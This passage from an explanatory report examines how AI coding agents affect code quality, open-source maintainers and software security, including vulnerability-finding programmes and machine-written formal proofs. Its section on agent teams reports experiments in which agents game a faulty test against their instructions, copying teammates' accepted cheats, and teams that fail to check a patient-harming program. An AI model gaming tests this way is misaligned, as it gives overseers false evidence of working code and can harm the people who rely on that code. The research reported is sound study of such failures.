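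Such a rise doesn't show that AI caused the incidents, and Faros benefits when customers worry about them. The measure is still worth watching because growth in incidents per change multiplies with growth in the number of changes. If incidents per change double while the number of changes rises by half, users experience three times as many incidents.

### Code that nobody understands

Programmers usually understand code they wrote themselves. When an agent writes the code, the reviewer may be the only person who has read it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, 32% of changes no longer had a human reviewer.

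In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested how well people understand code that an agent wrote for them. They randomly assigned 54 computer science students to one of two tools and gave them up to 50 minutes to build a web version of a game similar to noughts and crosses. One tool was an agent that edited the code directly. The other was a chatbot that offered only short, generic examples, so students had to write or adapt the code themselves. Afterwards the students answered questions about their code, then extended it without the agent.

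Students with the agent built better first versions in less time but scored much lower on the questions, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. Their extended versions were slightly better, but only because they had started from better code. When the researchers adjusted for the quality of the first version, their extended versions were worse. Beginners with the agent also produced first versions as accurate as more skilled students' were, so the finished code didn't show who understood it.

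The students worked on a small project with GPT-4.1, which is an old model. A current agent could probably have made the extension on its own. But when the agent is unavailable or wrong, a company still needs someone who understands the code.

### The load on volunteer maintainers

Maintainers of open-source projects have to deal with AI-written code even if they don't use AI themselves. In Kraishan's data, Copilot's pull requests received an average of 3.6 human reviews each. Claude Code's pull requests changed a median of 495 lines, compared with 52 for those written by people. The median wait for a first human review was 12.6 hours for Claude Code's pull requests, compared with one to four hours for the other agents'.

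Maintainers also spend time reviewing changes they then refuse. If a review takes 20 minutes and maintainers refuse half of the changes that pass the tests, as METR found, they spend 40 minutes reviewing for each change they accept.

Accepted changes create more work later. Rahman and colleagues found that people make most of the later modifications to agents' code, however these are counted. They also cite Sawada and colleagues, who found that people do about 83% of the maintenance on files that AI created. When an agent modifies agent-written code, it is nearly always code that the same agent wrote.

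Maintainers may also get less in return for this work. *The Customer Is the Builder* cites a theoretical model by Koren and colleagues in which people increasingly use open-source code through AI tools, and so give maintainers less of the feedback and other benefits that keep projects going. If the model is right, maintainers would have less reason to keep up the packages that agents rely on, just as demand for those packages grows. Nobody has yet measured the size of this effect.

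### When agents work in teams

Companies can add more agents to do the checking, but teams of agents can fail in ways that single agents don't. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on how cheating spreads. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. Their instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could still submit correct code or report the faulty test.

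Only 7% of agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated when they worked alone. When a shared record showed that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

Rejecting the cheats did not stop other agents from cheating, because they could still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the test. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them in the record cheated as well.

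Early warnings from an honest agent worked much better. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. That fell to 12 after one warning and 2 after a second. But once the cheat was marked as accepted in the record, 82% still cheated after a warning. Switching to a new agent also helped. On a new problem, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again within the same conversation, compared with 39% of new agents given only the previous agent's notes. Of agents that had never seen a cheat, 32% cheated.

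Vaid put a faulty test in every problem and planted the first cheat in most experiments, so these rates don't show how often agents cheat in ordinary projects. The rates also depend on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Agents in teams can also neglect to check the finished product. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked single agents and teams to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each team had a manager and eight coders. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but no program could do both.

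With Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs did. With Claude Opus 4.7, the gap was 36 points. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap with Mythos Preview was only 3 points, so a team's result on one task is a poor guide to its result on another.

In the sepsis task, teams did worse than single agents mainly because of diffusion of responsibility. Agents kept to their own parts, and teams were less likely to test the whole program, notice that it would harm patients and repair it. Across the models, single agents did 24 points better than teams, but only 4 points better once the researchers accounted for these three behaviours. This explanation fitted the news task less well.

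Having the agents review one another's code did not reliably help, even when their instructions stressed safety, and neither did a group chat. In the best remedy, the manager wrote down safety requirements for the whole system before dividing up the work, and one agent was responsible for meeting them and had permission to change any file. The researchers tested only Claude models. Because safety and cost were conflicting goals, part of the gap reflects a different trade-off between them rather than a coding error.

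### Whether better models will remove these limits

Automated code review is improving quickly. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from real bugs that people had found and fixed. An agent reviews the change that introduced a bug, without knowing that there is one, and succeeds if one of its five most important comments identifies the bug. On open-source projects, the best result rose from 47.7% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 71.9% with Claude Opus 5 in five months.

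Claude Opus 5 caught 64.2% of the bugs that were found only after the change was merged. Human reviewers had missed all of these, so adding an agent to human review could have stopped nearly two-thirds of them. There is also still room for cheap improvements. Prompting agents to explore the project more raised performance by up to 5.8% and cost 10% more, and even the best model ran code in fewer than one in ten of its steps.

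Replacing human reviewers is harder than helping them. Agents' performance dropped by up to 25.5% on a large company's private code, partly because more of the bugs there required knowledge of the wider project. Agents also did worse on large changes, the kind that longer time horizons make possible. The benchmark doesn't count false alarms, which take up reviewers' time. An agent may also overlook the same mistakes as the model that wrote the code.

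Growth in the volume of code offsets part of the improvement in review. If the number of changes triples and each is as likely as before to contain a bug, reviewers must miss only a third as many bugs per change to keep the total number missed constant. When the share of bugs caught rose from 47.7% to 71.9%, the share missed fell by a little less than half, from 52% to 28%. But better models may also write fewer bugs per change.

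Better tests would also help, and agents can write them with little effort. But a test only checks what its author thought to specify, and in Vaid's experiments a single faulty test was enough to start the cheating. Even formal verification, which proves mathematically that code meets a specification, requires someone to decide what the specification should be.

Reviewing, testing and maintaining will therefore probably get faster before deciding does. If agents did everything except deciding ten times faster, the ten-hour change would take 2.35 hours, and people would spend 64% of that time deciding what to build. To go faster still, a company would have to spend less time on each decision or let agents make more of them.

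## Will the software be more or less secure?

The number of vulnerabilities in the world's software depends on how fast developers add them and how fast they remove them:

change in vulnerabilities = new code × vulnerabilities per line − vulnerabilities found and fixed

Suppose programmers add 100 vulnerabilities a month and fix 90, so the total grows by 10. If agents triple the amount of code written each month and halve the number of vulnerabilities per line, programmers would add 3 × ½ × 100 = 150 a month. They would have to fix 150 a month, two-thirds more than now, to stop the total from growing. If the amount of code only doubled, halving the rate per line would leave the number of new vulnerabilities unchanged.

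The danger depends on how many vulnerabilities there are and on whether attackers find them before users have installed a fix. Attackers and defenders can use the same AI models to search for them.

### Flaws in AI-written code

AI models still often write insecure code when a task allows for a security flaw. In 2026, Veracode, which sells code-checking tools, found that models introduced a risky flaw in roughly 44% of code-generation tasks, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Veracode's 2025 report, which tested more than 100 models on 80 tasks, put the figure at 45%. If the two tests are comparable, newer models have hardly improved at security, though they have become much better at writing code that works.

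Veracode chose its 2025 tasks because each had a known insecure solution, so these rates don't measure how often ordinary AI-written code is vulnerable. The same caution applies to BaxBench, a benchmark in which models write the server side of web applications. Cable (2026), in *The AI bugpocalypse is here. Now what?*, says even the best models write vulnerable code there roughly 20% to 40% of the time. Results on BaxBench depend on whether the prompt mentions security and whether the count includes programs that don't work, and Cable doesn't specify either. His company, Corridor, sells security for AI coding.

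Neither figure compares AI with human programmers on the same tasks, so the halved rate in the example above is an assumption. AI-written code could just as well have more vulnerabilities per line than human code.

Cable's customers increasingly find flaws caused by missing context. For example, a check on who may open a file can look correct but break the company's access rules. A stronger model can read more of the code base, but it can't follow rules that the company never wrote down.

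Such faults are also hard to find afterwards. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with logic bugs, in which software breaks an implicit rule about how it should work. These bugs rarely cause the failures, such as crashes, that automated tools detect. Anthropic tried four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest worked best.

Developers can also reduce flaws by choosing a memory-safe programming language such as Rust or Go. These languages stop most ordinary code from reading or writing outside the memory set aside for it, which the older languages C and C++ allow. Cable cites estimates that memory-safe languages could prevent 60% to 70% of the vulnerabilities in products written in C and C++. Google has been writing more of Android's new code in memory-safe languages, and memory errors fell from 76% of Android's serious reported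 vulnerabilities in 2019 to 35% in 2022. Google warns that this correlation doesn't prove the languages caused the drop.

Agents make it easier to write new code in a safer language or to rewrite an old library in one. But a safer language doesn't prevent mistakes in who may see which data, so a growing share of the remaining flaws will be ones like these that depend on context.

### Early access for defenders

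AI companies have started giving defenders strong models before the public gets them. Anthropic (2026) launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, giving the unreleased Claude Mythos Preview to organisations whose software much of the world relies on, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. The aim was to repair important software before attackers had equally capable models.

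Anthropic and about 50 partners quickly found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, according to the company's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two Firefox versions earlier.

By October, Anthropic had counted at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities that partners found between April and July, and 5,500 more from its own scans of open-source software. It rated more than 33,000 of them high or critical. The 129,000 figure comes from a survey that only some partners answered, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

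Outsiders can't check the partners' results. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can patch their own software without announcing what they found. The security expert Bruce Schneier objected to this secrecy in June. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he also disputed that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models and noted that almost none of the reported ones had a patch.

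For open-source software, Anthropic publishes a ledger with a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding that it has reported or plans to report. When it later releases the details, anyone can check that they match the fingerprint. A match shows that Anthropic didn't alter the finding after publishing the fingerprint, but not that the finding was important.

In October Anthropic also expanded its programme for security professionals outside Glasswing. The programme now has three levels of access. In a test of Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 security tasks, reported by The Hacker News, ordinary users were blocked on all 50, users with access for defensive work on 46, and users with access for authorised attack testing on none. Defenders who must prove that a flaw is exploitable therefore need the attack-testing level.

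### Finding faster than fixing

Repairs take much longer in open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. Anthropic's dashboard of its open-source findings (2026) showed these totals for 2 November.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from Claude | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
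| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an independent check, so some of those may be false alarms. As far as the company knows, about one in eight reported findings has a patch.

VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, takes a harsher view of the project. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts nearly 12,000 new findings but only 15 new fixes between 8 September and 2 November. It uses the ledger, which marked 217 findings as fixed when the dashboard counted 629. The ledger lists only 7,349 findings and reveals their details in stages, so the dashboard is the better guide to the number of patches.

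Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. VulnCheck takes the roughly 1,650 duplicates as a sign that other people find the same flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. That is a real risk, but the duplicates aren't evidence of it.

The flaws in the backlog were in the software before Claude found them, so the backlog does not mean that AI has added vulnerabilities. Each patch reduces the number of flaws, however large the backlog. But if one model can find a flaw, other models probably can too, so every month of delay in patching it gives attackers more time to find it.

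CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, gained 93,450 entries in 2026 up to 9 November, or about 300 a day. VulnCheck traced 442 of them, about 0.5%, to Anthropic. The count depends on how hard people look for flaws as well as on how many exist, so it can't show whether software is becoming less secure.

In May, Anthropic said that a serious vulnerability found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average to patch. By then, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious ones reported to them. An average over completed patches leaves out the vulnerabilities still unpatched, so the typical delay must be longer.

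Maintainers have to check each report before they can fix anything. Some told Anthropic they were short of time and asked it to slow down. In *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*, Kovacs (2026) writes that in October the company introduced OSS Scanner, which lets projects request AI-written reports that no person has reviewed. This removes a delay at Anthropic but moves the checking to the maintainers.

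The extra work can be considerable. Of 34 published OSS Scanner reports on curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, the maintainers decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and had not yet assessed nine. They examined about four reports for every vulnerability they confirmed. By contrast, the security firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. The curl results cover only one project, and the firms' figure overstates how many reports lead to a repair because it includes real bugs that someone had already reported or that maintainers won't fix.

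Companies with their own security staff can move faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a tool for scanning and repairing a customer's own code, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports a similar effort at Anthropic itself. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes a plan to shift the company's support gradually from finding vulnerabilities to disclosing them, fixing them and getting the patches installed. However, Veracode and the password-manager company 1Password have shown that patches written by AI can also introduce new flaws.

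About a third of the vulnerabilities known to be under attack in the first half of 2025 had been exploited on or before the day they became public, according to VulnCheck's data. Faster patching after disclosure comes too late for the first victims of those attacks.

Only two of the 442 vulnerabilities traced to Anthropic are known to have been used in attacks. VulnCheck treats this as evidence that the vulnerabilities matter little to attackers, but the evidence is weak. The number could also be low because early repair prevented attacks or because some attacks went undetected.

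Someone who finds a vulnerability usually gives the software's maintainers 90 days before publishing it, or publishes about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner. Anthropic plans to shorten the period to 30 days for serious vulnerabilities from January 2027. A shorter period makes sense if attackers can find the same flaws with their own models. But if maintainers can't keep up, more flaws will become public before a patch exists.

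### Proving that code is safe

Finding and fixing flaws one by one can't show that none remain. A test runs a program on particular inputs, and even a function that compares two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible pairs of inputs, too many to test. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program behaves as required on every input.

A formal proof about code starts with a precise model of what each instruction does. Someone then writes a specification, which states the required behaviour. For a function that returns the larger of two numbers, the specification could be that the result is at least as large as both and equal to one of them. The proof derives the specified behaviour from the model and the code in small logical steps, and a program called a proof checker verifies each step.

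AI suits the work of writing proofs because the checker catches its mistakes. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter how much nonsense a model invents, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. A person needs to trust the small checker and read the specification, but doesn't have to read the proof.

Labour used to be the main obstacle to proving software correct. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the proof for seL4, a small operating system kernel, at about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem, a formal-methods company, announced proofs for 123 open-source libraries. Claude wrote the 180 million lines of proof in a few weeks, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026).

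The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for testing open-source software by fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the team turned existing fuzz tests into statements to prove. The proof covers every input up to a set size, whereas a fuzz test can show only that the inputs it tried caused no crash.

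EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) sets out the guarantee. For 239 test programs built from the libraries, any input under 64 megabytes leads to a normal exit, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs concern the compiled code, so a mistake in the compiler can't undermine them. They also have clear limits:

- Each test program calls only part of its library, and the guarantee doesn't extend to the rest.
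- The model assumes a single thread, a fixed amount of memory, a simplified Linux and a RISC-V processor, a type that few ordinary computers use.
- A library that always returned a wrong answer without crashing could still pass, unless the test happened to check the answer.
- Claude had to repair some libraries first, so users of the old versions don't benefit. It also failed to prove some targets, whose specifications Anthropic is publishing.

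The proof for seL4 is much stronger, because it shows that the kernel does what its specification requires, so the 180 million lines and the 20 person-years measure different achievements. But they do show that a useful, limited guarantee is now practical for libraries that would never have had 20 person-years of expert attention.

Other teams are removing some of the limits. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof about a whole program on x86, the processor type in most servers and many laptops. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues at Google (2026) went beyond crashes and proved security properties of the library behind the messaging app Signal, including that stealing today's keys doesn't reveal earlier messages. Their proofs cover the unmodified code, compiled for the Arm processors that most phones use.

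AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof for Signal. These depend on 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that people have to trust, and an error there could make a valid proof worthless. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that writing specifications and choosing the right assumptions has become the bottleneck now that proofs take little effort to produce. The same problem applies to flaws in AI-written code, since a proof can't enforce an access rule that nobody has stated.

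Flaws can also lie outside the code that was proved correct. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified data-compression program. The fuzzer found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the unverified software that the program ran on.

Adopting verified code may take longer than producing the proofs. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* notes that some old languages, such as COBOL, may lack the mathematical descriptions needed for a proof, and that people might not switch to verified code even when it exists. A proof about compiled code applies to only one version, so each update needs a new proof. Falling AI prices make those proofs cheaper, but someone still has to make verification part of every release.

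### Whether attackers or defenders gain first

The essay *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, by a former vulnerability researcher, gives the strongest reason to expect attackers to gain first. Skilled attackers used to be scarce and went after valuable targets such as browsers, so routers, printers and hospital equipment received little attention. AI makes it easy to search those devices for vulnerabilities too. Browsers and phones have expert security teams and update themselves, but a technician may have to visit some other devices in person to install a patch.

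The defenders' head start was also short compared with the time repairs take. If downloadable models still trailed the best closed ones by the four to seven months AISI measured, models matching Mythos Preview would have become available to anyone between August and November 2026. By 2 November, maintainers had patched one in eight of the open-source vulnerabilities Anthropic had reported. That month, Britain's NCSC described a rise in AI-assisted attacks that used familiar kinds of weakness, as one would expect if slow repair is the main problem.

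Defenders have a different advantage because they can search software before they release it. In the example at the start, agents added 150 vulnerabilities a month instead of 100. Claude Opus 5 caught 64% of the bugs that human reviewers had missed in the benchmark by Yang and colleagues. If it did as well on those 150 vulnerabilities, 54 would reach users, about half as many as before AI. The benchmark covered bugs in general, and vulnerabilities may be harder to spot, but catching a third of them would cancel the increase.

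Anthropic expects a dangerous period, while people find vulnerabilities faster than they patch them, followed by safer software. It has an interest in this view because it sells the models that scan code for vulnerabilities, but the argument doesn't depend on its products. The order of events is plausible because a developer can start scanning new code immediately, whereas old software keeps its flaws until someone repairs it and users install the update.

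The safer period will arrive at different times for different software. Companies that scan every change and update their products automatically could already have safer software in 2027. Volunteer projects may need years to work through their security reports, and devices whose makers no longer issue updates will only become easier to attack.

Scanning software before release also protects it for less time when models improve quickly. People use software for years, so an attacker in late 2027 can search a program from 2026 with a much better model than its developer had. Developers will have to scan old releases again with each new generation of models. Memory-safe languages and formal proofs protect software for longer, because even a more capable attacker can't cause an error that the language or a valid proof rules out.
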